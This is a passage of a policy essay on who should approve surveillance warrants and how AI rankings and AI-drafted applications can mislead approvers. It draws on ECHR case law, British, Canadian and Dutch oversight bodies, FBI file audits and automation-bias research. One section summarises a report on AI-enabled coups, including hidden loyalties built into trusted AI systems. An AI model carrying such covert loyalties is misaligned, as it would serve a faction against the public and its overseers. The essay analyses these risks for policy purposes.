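The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, has set its own tests, which also cover national security. *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) is the most instructive case because Russian law looked strict on paper. The security services needed a judge's order to intercept a call. But Russian judges did not receive material about informants or undercover agents, and they did not check whether there was a reasonable suspicion against the person or whether the interception was proportionate. The services also had equipment with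 direct access to the phone networks, so they could intercept calls without showing anyone an order. The court found a violation, but it accepted that approvers need not be judges if they are sufficiently independent of the executive and can verify the grounds for suspicion.

In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the Strasbourg court considered approval by a justice minister too political to provide the necessary guarantees. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), it held that a body independent of the executive must authorise bulk interception from the outset. It found that Britain had broken this rule under its older law because a minister alone had issued the warrants.

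Britain had already changed its system by then, after an earlier ruling by the EU court. It chose IPCO staff, who are neither supervisors nor judges, to approve requests for communications data. IPCO's *Authorisations* explains that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner delegates these decisions to them. This gives the police an outside approver without asking judges to read hundreds of thousands of requests. The intelligence agencies can still approve their own requests for communications data on national security grounds.

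### The British double lock

Interception of Marsh's calls goes through the double lock. The agency's officials apply to the Secretary of State, usually the Home Secretary in a case like this. The minister decides whether a warrant is necessary on one of the permitted grounds, such as preventing serious crime, and whether the intrusion is proportionate. A judicial commissioner then reviews that decision before the agency may start listening. When the police want to hack a device, a chief officer, who is a very senior supervisor, usually makes the first decision instead of a minister.

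The commissioner's task is narrower than the phrase "double lock" suggests. Section 23 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, *Approval of warrants by Judicial Commissioners*, requires commissioners to review the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the principles a court would apply in judicial review. In ordinary judicial review, a judge asks whether the official followed the law and reached a conclusion a reasonable person could reach, not what she would have decided herself. But the commissioner must also take enough care to meet the act's general duties on privacy, and British courts examine proportionality more closely when a decision affects human rights.

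Much therefore depended on how the commissioners read the section. In 2018 the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, published a notice on their approach. Computer Weekly reported that it let commissioners challenge necessity and proportionality more than many commentators had expected. This might decide Marsh's case. If the application rests on two calls to a suspect and ninth place in a ranking, a minister could perhaps reasonably think that a tap was worthwhile, but a commissioner who examines proportionality for herself would want to know what ninth place means.

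A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister may then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide. If it was the Investigatory Powers Commissioner who refused, the minister can take no further step under the section.

Few judges could assess the ranking unaided. They can ask the Technology Advisory Panel, which Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes as three academics and three specialists with backgrounds in defence or intelligence. Each member is contracted for 20 days a year, although the chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, says she works more. The panel has trained commissioners in AI and written an aid for assessing whether an AI use is proportionate. It also raises emerging technologies on its own initiative, but Calder says it would rarely get involved in specific details. Computer Weekly understands that the current commissioner,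 Sir Brian Leveson, did not consult the panel before approving an order in January 2025 that concerned Apple's encrypted storage. IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that the order exists, and Calder says the panel is consulted appropriately. Still, a commissioner will not ask the panel about a technical question that they have not noticed in an application.

### Canada's review of reasons

Canada also requires a judge's review after a minister's approval, but the judge is one person working part-time. The Intelligence Commissioner must be a retired superior court judge, and the cabinet appoints him for a fixed term. He reviews certain authorisations for two agencies, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on a blog about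 Canadian signals intelligence, notes that authorisations last up to twelve months and take effect only if he approves them. CSIS can request a longer period for large foreign datasets.

The minister must give written "conclusions", which are in effect reasons, and the commissioner decides whether they are reasonable, which in Canadian law means justified, transparent and intelligible. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) gives an example. CSIS can get permission for its officers and sources to break the law in defined ways, such as taking part in a crime to keep the trust of a group they have infiltrated. In 2025 the minister approved nine classes of such acts. The commissioner, Simon Noël, accepted eight and refused the only new one.

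Some of the acts in that class seemed to conflict with limits that Parliament had set, such as the ban on causing bodily harm. The minister had repeated the wording of these limits without explaining how they applied to the acts, and had not considered how the acts might affect institutions such as universities, the press and political bodies. Noël refused to approve the class because the minister had not done this reasoning, without ruling that the class could never be lawful.

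This power is modest, which Wark sees as its merit. In *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, Wark describes an office that only makes sure decision-makers "have got it right", without trying to hold things up. It works best when ministers are careless, because it forces them to think through a decision and write down their reasoning. It would probably work less well against a minister who had bad intentions but could present a well-drafted case. Noël also authorises categories of activity, so his approval would seldom concern a particular person like Marsh.

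His technical knowledge comes partly from the agencies he reviews, which occasionally brief him and decide what would be useful to him. But he publishes his decisions with secret details removed, so outsiders can read why he refused a request. He has also imposed conditions when refusing outright would have been excessive. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years, and he allowed one year because the agency had not given him information about an earlier breach. He approved the renewal after CSIS supplied the information.

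### The Dutch board

In the Netherlands, a minister and then an independent board must approve each use of an intrusive power by the intelligence services. The interior minister decides for the civilian service and the defence minister for the military service. The board, known as the TIB, then decides whether the minister's permission was lawful. Two of its three members have broad experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. They consider whether the measure is necessary, proportionate, as targeted as possible and the least intrusive one that would work, and whether the request meets the formal requirements. If the board rules against the minister, the service may not act. The board considered 4,615 requests in 2025, about 89 a week. Most permissions last three months, after which the service must ask again.

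One ruling in the TIB's annual report for 2025 illustrates the value of technical knowledge. The military service asked to hack a target without describing the specific technical risks, but the board already knew of risks that the service could have described. It ruled the permission unlawful because neither the minister nor the board could judge proportionality without that description. The risks matter because hacking can damage a computer or open it to other intruders. A panel of judges might not have noticed the omission.

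A technical member could be similarly useful with AI. An engineer shown the ranking that put Marsh ninth would probably ask how often the model had been wrong about people it ranked ninth. A good judge might ask this too, but the engineer could better assess the answer.

The board's rulings are no longer always final. Since July 2024, a temporary law has let ministers appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, in investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. In May 2025 the Council quashed a ruling for the first time in the cases the board recounts, because the board had misunderstood both the scope of the permission and how the service would reduce the data. It ordered the board to decide again. The case is a fair argument for allowing appeals, since an independent approver can get the facts wrong just as a minister can.

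However, the board now has to set out every legal point in a refusal in case the minister appeals, which takes up a large share of its 17 staff members' time. A refusal therefore now takes more work to write than an approval. Parliament is interested in going further, and after a debate in May 2025 it asked the government to examine a right of appeal against the board's rulings ahead of a wider reform of the law, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

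### A minister, a judge or both

The case for having ministers approve warrants begins with the political judgement that intelligence work requires. Tapping a foreign trade official's phone may be lawful and still be a mistake, because discovery could wreck a negotiation. A minister can weigh that risk, and parliament can punish her if she gets it wrong. Voters have no such hold over a judge who refuses a warrant that might have prevented a bombing. Secrecy weakens this argument, because parliament can rarely question a minister about a warrant it has never heard of. The argument also has little to do with most criminal cases, since listening to a suspect like Peter Marsh raises no delicate question of foreign policy.

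Ministers are also busy. The Home Secretary personally authorised 2,345 interception and property warrants in 2014, around nine per working day, while running a large department. Ministers also have a stake in the result. Newspapers will blame the Home Secretary if a smuggling ring succeeds, but are unlikely to find out if she approves a pointless phone tap.

A judge has no such stake, because her career does not depend on catching smugglers. She also has long experience in assessing whether evidence supports a claim. But she hears only the agency's side, and she may hesitate to contradict officials about threats she has never dealt with.

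Some states require approval from both a minister, who decides whether the operation is wise, and a judge, who decides whether it is lawful. Britain reached this arrangement as a compromise. In 2015 David Anderson, a barrister who had reviewed the country's terrorism laws, recommended that judicial commissioners issue interception warrants themselves, with ministers certifying the need for some warrants that concerned defence or foreign policy. The government left the decision with ministers and added the commissioners as a check. In *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) described strong independent scrutiny as the act's hallmark.

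Two approvers may be less than twice as careful as one. The minister may sign more readily if she knows that a judge will review the case, and the judge may assume that the minister had good reason to sign. Commissioners rarely refuse applications, but this could be because the applications are excellent or because each approver relied on the other.

In Britain, ministers can still authorise some activities without a commissioner's approval. The foreign secretary, for example, can authorise the intelligence services to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. In November 2023 IPCO inspectors found that some of these applications cited documents the inspectors had not seen, and they asked for them. The foreign secretary refused on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, saying the documents were outside the commissioner's remit. It was the first time any public authority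 had refused the commissioner a document. A new foreign secretary released them in September, after the commissioner formally demanded them.

### Urgent cases

All these systems need a way to handle emergencies, such as a call from a kidnapper, when the police cannot wait for a judge. Under the British urgent procedure, the agency can start as soon as the minister or chief officer has agreed, and a commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve the warrant. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the agency must stop as soon as it can. The commissioner may then order it to destroy what it collected or let it keep the material on conditions. Whatever the agency did before the refusal remains lawful.

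In 2024, IPCO recorded 3,058 interception warrants, of which 264 (about 9%) were urgent. For equipment interference, which mostly means hacking, 565 of 3,028 warrants were urgent, so 19% began without the second lock. Many of these cases may have been real emergencies, but outsiders cannot tell from the published numbers.

The Dutch rules are stricter about the material gathered. A minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once, but the service must send the board a written request without delay. If the board then finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy everything it has gathered. The procedure is available only if the service has to act within seven days of learning of the need. Its use fell from 5.7% of requests in 2023 to 2.9% in 2025, after the TIB and its fellow regulator pressed the services to submit urgent cases faster. In four cases in 2025,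 the board found that a service had wrongly treated a request as urgent. It recorded these errors but imposed no consequences, which gives the services little reason to be careful.

*Zakharov* gives an example of a bad urgent procedure. Russian services could intercept for 48 hours without a judge's order. The judge had no power to decide whether the case had been urgent, or whether the services should destroy what they had collected.

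Agencies do not always need to act before getting approval, because approvers can decide urgent requests quickly. In both 2024 and 2025, Canada's commissioner issued one decision urgently and gave his reasons later. In Britain, police can mark a request for communications data as "Priority 2", and IPCO's staff then try to decide it within six working hours. The share of requests marked this way more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%, and inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the category. The share fell to 18% by November after IPCO intervened, but routine requests had to wait longer in the meantime.

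AI could make urgent cases more common, because a model that scores live data can raise an alarm at any hour. AI also makes a later refusal harder to carry out. Suppose the agency listens to Marsh for two days under an urgent warrant and runs every call through a model. By the time a commissioner refuses, the software may have produced transcripts and summaries, and raised his sister's score because she rings him every evening. Deleting the recordings would not remove any of that, so the order would have to cover everything the model had derived from the calls, and the agency would need records good enough to find it.

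### An approver who wants the abuse

The approvers discussed so far have been, at worst, careless, overworked or too trusting. A harder case is an approver who understands exactly what the system will do and wants it done.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that seizing power illegally has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. Those people could refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems can do enough of this work, a small group may no longer need their cooperation. The report describes three ways this could happen: leaders could deploy systems openly loyal to them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people could keep the most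 capable systems to themselves.

The report is mainly about coups, but its argument also applies to surveillance, which requires much less advanced technology. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of about 16 million. Much of their work was listening, reading, summarising and filing, which language models already do cheaply.

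The Stasi also gives reason to doubt how much protection the need for human cooperation ever gave, since it was able to recruit 91,000 people. Most officials in most states do what their superiors ask, particularly when each handles only a small part of the task. The need for staff made mass surveillance expensive and leaks more likely, but it did not reliably lead officials to refuse.

In March 2004 the US Justice Department concluded that part of a secret National Security Agency programme, which President George W. Bush had authorised after the attacks of September 2001, lacked an adequate legal basis. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify the programme, and Bush renewed it without him. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials then prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to changes. Comey's refusal alone did not stop the programme. It mattered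 because losing so many senior officials at once would have damaged Bush politically. AI would not have spared him that damage. But the ordinary staff who carry out such a programme have less influence when they threaten to leave if software can take over their work.

Suppose a British Home Secretary wants to know who is behind a drivers' strike that Marsh has joined. In the past she would have needed several analysts and probably a lawyer, any of whom might have objected. Now one willing official could run a model over records the agency already holds and have a list of names by evening. This misuse of the data would very likely be unlawful, but no one would have to approve it beforehand.

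If she then wants to listen to the organisers' calls, she needs a judicial commissioner's agreement. She can give her own approval and move a supervisor who objects to other duties, but the commissioner is the first person in the chain whom she cannot simply replace. Under the 2016 act, a connection with trade union activity is not enough by itself to make a warrant necessary, so the application would have to allege something like sabotage. The commissioner could refuse if the evidence for that was thin, but might well not notice if officials had invented it.

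Commissioners are fairly well protected against dismissal. They must hold or have held high judicial office. According to IPCO's *Judicial Commissioners reappointed*, the Prime Minister appoints them on the recommendation of the Lord Chancellor, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the country's most senior judges. Both Houses of Parliament must vote to remove a commissioner during her term, except in a few cases, such as a prison sentence, when the Prime Minister can act alone.

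The commissioners' independence is less well protected on tenure and funding. They serve three-year terms and need reappointment to stay on. Judges on the American surveillance court serve for up to seven years, cannot be reappointed, and keep their lifetime posts on other federal courts. The Home Secretary also sets IPCO's budget, which fell by about 4% for 2025/26, to £15.31 million. In October 2024 IPCO cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and their yearly commitment from 90 days to 80, which reduced the total from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO expects to manage this without a worse service. Nothing suggests that ministers meant any of this as pressure. But the minister whose warrants the commissioners review also controls their budget, so a government could weaken scrutiny without dismissing anyone.

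A legislature can also keep an approver but reduce what it approves. The Dutch temporary law moved several powers from prior approval by the TIB to another regulator, which supervises them during and after use. That regulator can also issue binding orders, so the law was not an attack on oversight, but it shows how easily a majority can replace prior approval with later supervision. The TIB ended its 2025 report by asking whether Dutch democracy could pass a stress test, and called it naive to think the country immune to threats from within.

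Another safeguard lies outside the state. In *Zakharov* the Strasbourg court attached importance to a rule that the security services must show their authorisation to the phone company before they get access. The state then needs the cooperation of the company's staff, who do not work for the leader. This does not stop the Home Secretary's list of strikers, because the agency already has the data and needs nothing from a company.

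### Whether elected leaders may direct their agencies

A serious counterargument is that an elected leader is entitled to have intelligence agencies follow her priorities, because voters choose governments partly for their views on crime, borders and security. Officials who obstruct a lawful policy because they dislike it are not defending democracy. Independent agencies also have a poor record. Much of what the Church committee exposed in the 1970s was work that the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover had undertaken on its own initiative, and closer control by ministers might have prevented some of it. On this view, reducing the number of officials whose cooperation is needed also reduces the number who can pursue their own politics.

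The reply is right that an elected government should set priorities. If it wants more effort against people-smuggling and less against drugs, no commissioner should be able to stop it. But that does not entitle the government to choose whose phone to tap. Winning an election gives a minister no evidence against a particular driver, and the approver must decide whether such evidence exists. The double lock keeps setting priorities reasonably separate from approving warrants. A commissioner can refuse a warrant but cannot order one, so she cannot impose her own policy.

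Timing is the harder problem, because leaders may be most tempted to misuse surveillance when their mandate is weakest. During the 2025 Canadian election, ministers issued intelligence authorisations while a convention required them to put off major decisions. CSIS said its request did not conflict with the convention because the decision was routine and any later minister could reverse it. CSE did not mention the convention in either of its two applications. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner considers compliance with the convention outside the commissioner's mandate, so Noël could only ask future ministers to address it in their reasons.

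An approver can also misuse a veto or be wrong, so elected leaders need a way to challenge a refusal. In the Dutch system, the minister can appeal to a court, which makes the decision instead of her, and the service may not act while the appeal is pending.

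## What the approver is shown

The judicial commissioner who decides whether to approve a tap on Peter Marsh's phone reads an application file written by officials who want her to agree. She never meets Marsh or sees the agency's screens. If the officials leave out an innocent explanation for his calls, even a careful and independent commissioner may approve a tap she would otherwise have refused.

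### What an application should contain

An application for a British interception warrant should cover a standard list of points. The table gives the main ones, with what the agency might write about Marsh.

| Part of the application | Invented entry for Marsh |
|---|---|
| Facts and background | He rang a suspect twice, drove near the port on six nights and came ninth of 2,300 in a ranking of possible couriers |
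| Necessity | His calls may reveal who pays the couriers, which would help to detect serious crime |
| Proportionality | The harm the smugglers do justifies listening for six months |
| Less intrusive alternatives | Following his van might alert the ring |
| Intrusion on others | The agency will also hear his sister and his customers |
| Handling | The agency will delete the recordings once it no longer needs them |

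Officials must add details if they expect to pick up a lawyer's or a journalist's communications. They should also present the case fairly and make all reasonable efforts to include information that weakens it. In the United States, applications under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act must show probable cause and include a certification by the FBI's director or deputy director that normal techniques could not reasonably obtain the information sought.

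Any of these entries can mislead the commissioner if part of it comes from a model. The model computed Marsh's ranking from his calls and journeys, so the three facts about him are not three separate pieces of evidence. The ranking adds only what the model has learned about how couriers behave. A commissioner who sees the ranking without the reasons for it cannot tell how much it adds, and may count the same two calls twice.

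Summaries can mislead by omitting evidence. Suppose the agency holds a receipt showing that the suspect bought a wardrobe that week and that Marsh delivered it. If a language model leaves the receipt out of its summary, an analyst who relies on that summary can state in good faith that she knows of nothing that weakens the case.

Models also produce false statements. One might report Marsh's old police caution as a conviction for smuggling cigarettes. The commissioner would have no reason to doubt such a plain and specific sentence, and it would probably influence her more than the ranking.

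An untraceable source is harder to notice because it can look like corroboration. An officer might copy the ranking into an intelligence note as "suspected courier", and another tool might later summarise the note. The application then states that "intelligence indicates" Marsh works for the ring. The commissioner reads this claim as support for the ranking, although the claim and the ranking came from the same model.

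### The FBI's application files

Approvers relied on misleading files long before language models existed, and the best measurements of this problem come from the FBI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears only the government's side of an application, and the target rarely gets to challenge the order later. Since 2001 the FBI has required its agents to keep a "Woods file" with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020), from New York University's Reiss Center, describes this as an internal way to ensure accuracy without the usual adversarial process.

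In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported significant errors or omissions in all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) describes his follow-up review of whether the problem was more widespread. His staff visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 applications about US persons from more than 700. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of them, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The staff found unsupported or apparently wrong statements in all 25 of the others, averaging about 20 problems per application, with about 65 in the worst.

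The FBI and the Justice Department then did their own review of the 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court. The department considered four of the errors material, according to its inspector general's final report, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). Of the other 205, 93 differed from the source document, 42 were wrong dates, 38 were typos, 17 had no support and 15 named the wrong source. In another 209 places, the Woods file lacked adequate support, which officials later found elsewhere. Among more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, at least 183 Woods files were missing or incomplete.

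The department concluded that none of the errors undermined probable cause, but it was assessing its own applications, and the inspector general made no judgement on this point. His staff did not choose the 29 applications at random, so nobody can use the 209 errors to estimate the total for all 7,000. The FBI pointed out that reviewers had flagged only 64 of about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications, or 2.4%.

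That share is fairly low, but one wrong statement can change how a judge sees a person. In one application, agents reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target had said this to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. The judge could not have discovered that from the application.

The Woods procedures would not reliably catch such an omission, because they test only whether each statement has support. A model that drafts only from cited documents could pass this test on every sentence and still omit the receipt for the wardrobe. The department began separate checks for omissions in May 2020, but only on a sample of applications.

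Supervisors were supposed to check every Woods file too. The auditors generally found no evidence of these checks except a signature, so they could not tell how thorough the supervisors had been. Some agents told the auditors that they verified only the new statements when renewing an order. In one case, errors in the first application reappeared in every renewal. A model that drafts renewals from the previous application would carry errors forward in the same way.

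### MI5 and the duty to ask

A British case concerned the last row of the table, the assurance that the agency will handle its material lawfully. A minister may issue a warrant only if she considers that there are satisfactory safeguards, including rules for deletion. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert powers, ruled in *Liberty and Privacy International* (2023) that MI5, the domestic security service, had seriously failed to meet these obligations from late 2014. MI5 kept data obtained under warrants in a computer system without proper arrangements for reviewing and deleting it, and an internal paper compared much of the system to the "wild west".

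MI5 did not tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner until February 2019. Sir Adrian Fulford, then the Commissioner, concluded that ministers had issued warrants, and judges had approved them, without understanding the true position. The double lock did not prevent this because both approvers relied on the same assurance.

However, MI5 had warned the Home Office in December 2016 of a "red" risk that it was not complying with the law on handling information. A report to the home secretary in March 2017 called the risk "very high" but added that MI5 seemed to be taking it seriously. Home Office officials treated it as a possible future problem and did not press for details. In October 2018, MI5 told them that the risk had fallen to amber and that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner. That month, an internal presentation told MI5's board that its systems were not handling data lawfully.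 Officials passed on a grade without the facts behind it, so the colours had much the same effect as a model's score.

The tribunal held that, given the repeated reports of a long-standing risk, it was irrational not to ask about the scale and nature of the problem, and that home secretaries had issued unlawful warrants between late 2014 and April 2019. It rejected the government's argument that the home secretary could rely on MI5's expertise and assume that its information was correct. Officials shared the responsibility, since the tribunal saw no sign that they had ever advised a home secretary how serious the risk was. The tribunal described a widespread corporate failure and declined to single anyone out.

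The tribunal also declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data. It reasoned that doing so would badly damage national security, and that MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material too long. But it would not assume that ministers would have issued every warrant if they had known the facts.

Under the ruling, an agency that seeks a warrant in someone's absence must disclose what that person would want the approver to know, much as police must when they ask for a search warrant. MI5 must report serious and long-standing breaches to the minister, but need not report every breach. The minister must ask questions when she has been put on notice of a problem.

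The home secretary's duty to ask questions is fairly limited, because a court will find a breach only if every reasonable minister would have asked. Nobody has tested how the duty applies to a model's flag. If she had read an inspection report that the courier model was often wrong, she would probably breach the duty by approving Marsh's tap without asking about the errors. A breach is less clear if she had no warning, although a bare "ninth of 2,300" seems an obvious reason to ask.

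### Questions to ask about a model

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel suggests questions for each of four stages in a model's life: concept, development, operation and exploitation of results.

At the concept stage, the panel asks whether the model would do something new or work at a much larger scale, why past behaviour should predict future behaviour, and why simpler rules would not work. A list of everyone who had rung a suspect and driven near the port at night might have worked as well as the courier model, and a commissioner could have understood it. The panel also asks about unavoidable biases and the effects of errors in both directions. The agency loses a lead if the model misses a courier, and Marsh and his sister lose months of privacy if it wrongly picks him out.

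Development covers training and testing. The panel asks where the data came from, how well it was labelled and which statistics were used to test the model. For Marsh's application, the commissioner would want to know who counted as a "known courier". If the agency used everyone whom police had stopped with smuggled goods, the model may have learned whom police tend to stop. The panel expects the warrant paperwork and the "model card", a document that describes a model, its data and its tests, to contain this information.

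At the operation stage, the main issue is whether this is an appropriate use of the model. If the agency trained it on lorry drivers at Dover, a van driver in Hull might look unusual for reasons unrelated to smuggling. The panel also asks whether people can understand the results and whether there are too many to inspect. An analyst could study twenty of the 2,300 entries properly, but probably not all of them.

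The questions on exploitation concern who receives the results, whether they are suitably trained and how they report harm that follows from a result. The panel also asks whether one model's output goes straight into another, or back into its own training data, without human intervention. If the agency adds Marsh's calls to its examples of courier behaviour before anyone has confirmed that he is a courier, an innocent delivery driver may later get a higher score.

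The hypothetical application answers almost none of these questions. The commissioner could send it back, or she could set the ranking aside and consider only the two calls to a suspect and the six nights near a port. Those are weak grounds for six months of listening.

The panel states that the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, and that its questions have no correct answers. IPCO (2025) explains that the panel is not a decision-making body and cannot constrain a commissioner's decision. The aid does not set a maximum error rate or require agencies to put their answers in the file. Its questions also cover the model more closely than the person, but even a well-tested model may provide only a weak reason to listen to Marsh.

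### Errors in AI-drafted documents

Most of the public evidence concerns police reports, which often supply the facts for later applications. Some AI errors in these reports are easy to spot. Sims describes one from Heber City, Utah, in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*. Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The error occurred because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the officer caught it before submitting the report. A plausible error, such as attributing a remark to the wrong person, would be easier to miss.

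In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge, found that immigration agents' reports on their use of force in Chicago did not match body-camera footage. In at least one case, an agent had given ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it to write a narrative. The Independent's *Judge blasts immigration agents using ChatGPT to write 'inaccurate' reports* quotes a criminologist, Ian Adams, calling this "a nightmare scenario". Courts judge force largely by what the particular officer perceived, and the chatbot had almost no information about that. Ellis wrote that ChatGPT "may explain" the inaccuracies but did not trace a particular error to it. An appeals panel blocked her injunction as overbroad but said her findings could support a narrower one, according to The New Republic's *Judge Rips Immigration Agent for Using ChatGPT to Write Protest Report*.

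An Israeli case from May 2025 is closer to a warrant application, because police were asking a judge to let them keep a suspect's phone. Their response to the court cited laws that do not exist. A lawyer named Kalderon told the court he suspected they had used ChatGPT. The police representative withdrew the response and said its writer had made a mistake in good faith (Ynetnews, *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case*). A prosecutor in Nevada County, California, cited three fabricated cases and blamed "scrivener's errors" (Toral, Bac and Soholt, 2026, *California Courts Send Clear Message*).

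There is far less evidence about intelligence summaries and covert surveillance applications. For example, outsiders cannot check the CIA's first machine-written report against its sources. The known errors were found when an officer reread a draft, a judge watched a video or a lawyer looked up a law. Few people could check a secret application this way, so the lack of known errors in these applications is weak evidence that the drafts are accurate.

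### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for officials to disclose their use of AI in the file. Two Arizona cases from late 2026 suggest that a bare disclosure may not satisfy anyone. In one, a state trooper stopped a driver who allegedly was going more than 100 miles an hour and smelled of alcohol. The report ended with a note that the trooper had used Truleo, an AI drafting tool. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the driver because he could not tell how much of the narrative AI had written and did not have the trooper's original account (ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*). Nobody had identified an error in the report, and prosecutors later charged the driver.

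A lawyer for the state police said that troopers must check each draft against the video and that a supervisor must then review it (Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*). But Fenzel could not confirm any of that from the note. In a second case, from the town of Gilbert, he found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight, again because he did not know how much AI had contributed. The county attorney's office has drafted more detailed wording for officers to use, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

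Fenzel's caution seems right, but it penalises officers who disclose their use of AI, since an officer who pastes in an AI draft without mentioning it avoids the problem. A useful disclosure would identify the passages AI wrote and include the officer's own notes and the first draft. This takes some storage and a few minutes per report. Approvers also need a way to learn about undisclosed use. IPCO plans to ask authorities about AI during inspections, but a commissioner reading Marsh's file still depends on the agency to mention the model.

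If each sentence linked to its source record, the commissioner could open the police caution and see for herself that it was not a conviction. This would take more of her time and involve some further intrusion, because another person would read about Marsh and everyone he calls. Links would not reveal a missing receipt unless she also searched the uncited records. A less demanding option would be for someone outside the investigation to check the file first. The inspector general asked the FBI to consider this, because agents who believe in their case may assume that a statement has support without looking.

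An error rate would help the commissioner interpret the ranking, if officials choose the right one. Suppose ten of the 2,300 people are couriers, and the model flags eight of them along with 2% of everyone else. It then flags 54 people, of whom 46 are innocent. The agency could truthfully call the model 98% accurate, although 85% of its flags are wrong. The commissioner needs to know how often people ranked about as high as Marsh turn out to be couriers. Finding out requires testing the model on old cases with known outcomes. Such cases are scarce in covert work because agencies often stop investigating people without establishing whether they were innocent.

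The most expensive remedy is an opposing advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who argues against the application. The Israeli police withdrew the invented laws they had cited because an opposing lawyer was present. An advocate could ask how the model treats night drivers and whether anyone has looked for an innocent reason for the two calls. She could not ask Marsh without revealing the investigation, so she might never learn about the wardrobe.

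The American surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers since 2015, mainly for new or significant legal questions. Appointing one in every case would be expensive. If an outside lawyer spent one hour on each of the more than 300,000 applications and warrants that IPCO authorised in 2024, Britain would need almost 190 full-time lawyers. Spending a full day on each of that year's 3,058 interception warrants would take about 14 lawyers, which seems affordable for a power this intrusive.

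## Whether approvers catch the machine's errors

A better application file helps only if the approver notices what is wrong with it. Suppose a system produces N automated flags, a share e of them are wrong, and the approver rejects a share d of those. Then N × e × (1 − d) wrong actions go ahead. If half of 1,000 flags are wrong and the approver rejects 60% of those, 200 people face an action that the approver should have refused.

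A second approver usually reads the same file as the first, so both are likely to miss the same errors. If the file wrongly records Peter Marsh's old police caution as a conviction for smuggling, both will probably believe it. If the second approver is equally skilled and her mistakes are unrelated to her colleague's, she catches 60% of the remaining 200 errors, and 80 get through. If she catches only a tenth of them, 180 get through.

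The gap widens with more layers of approval. Marsh's case passes through an analyst, a supervisor, a minister and a judicial commissioner. Four independent checks of this quality would let through about 13 of the 500 errors. If the last three people each catch only a tenth of the errors that reach them, about 146 get through. Extra approvers help only to the extent that they miss different errors, so one who opens the original call records may add more than one who reads the file twice. Likewise, if a language model drafted the application and a similar model checks it for the commissioner, the two may well miss the same things.

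The formula leaves out the correct flags that an approver rejects. She could catch every error by refusing every request, so d means little on its own. The formula also treats d as fixed, but d varies with the kind of error and the time she has for each case. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make error detection depend on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether she can act on them effectively. A commissioner can refuse a warrant, so most of the doubt concerns the first two conditions.

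### Automation bias in experiments

In an early test of automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some students also had a computer that alerted them to events that needed attention. When the computer missed an event, its users noticed the event only 59% of the time, while students without a computer noticed 97% of the same events. Users also often followed wrong instructions from the computer when reliable instruments contradicted it.

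Both mistakes could occur with Marsh's application, if the approver accepted the false conviction and never asked about the missing wardrobe receipt.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, asked whether laws take this weakness into account. He collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed American risk-scoring tools. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from the tool's output, and others required the human's part to be "meaningful". He concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because promising human review helps agencies justify faulty tools and blame the junior officials who use them. He proposed that agencies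 justify a tool publicly and win approval before adopting it.

Green was right that lawmakers should have tested whether approvers catch the machine's errors instead of assuming that they do. But much of the research at that time used untrained volunteers on short tasks that affected no real person, so it was reasonable to wonder whether experienced officials would do better.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), an essay against loose use of the phrase "human in the loop", describes a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Where the AI outperformed the person, adding the person lowered performance. Otherwise, the combination did better than either alone.

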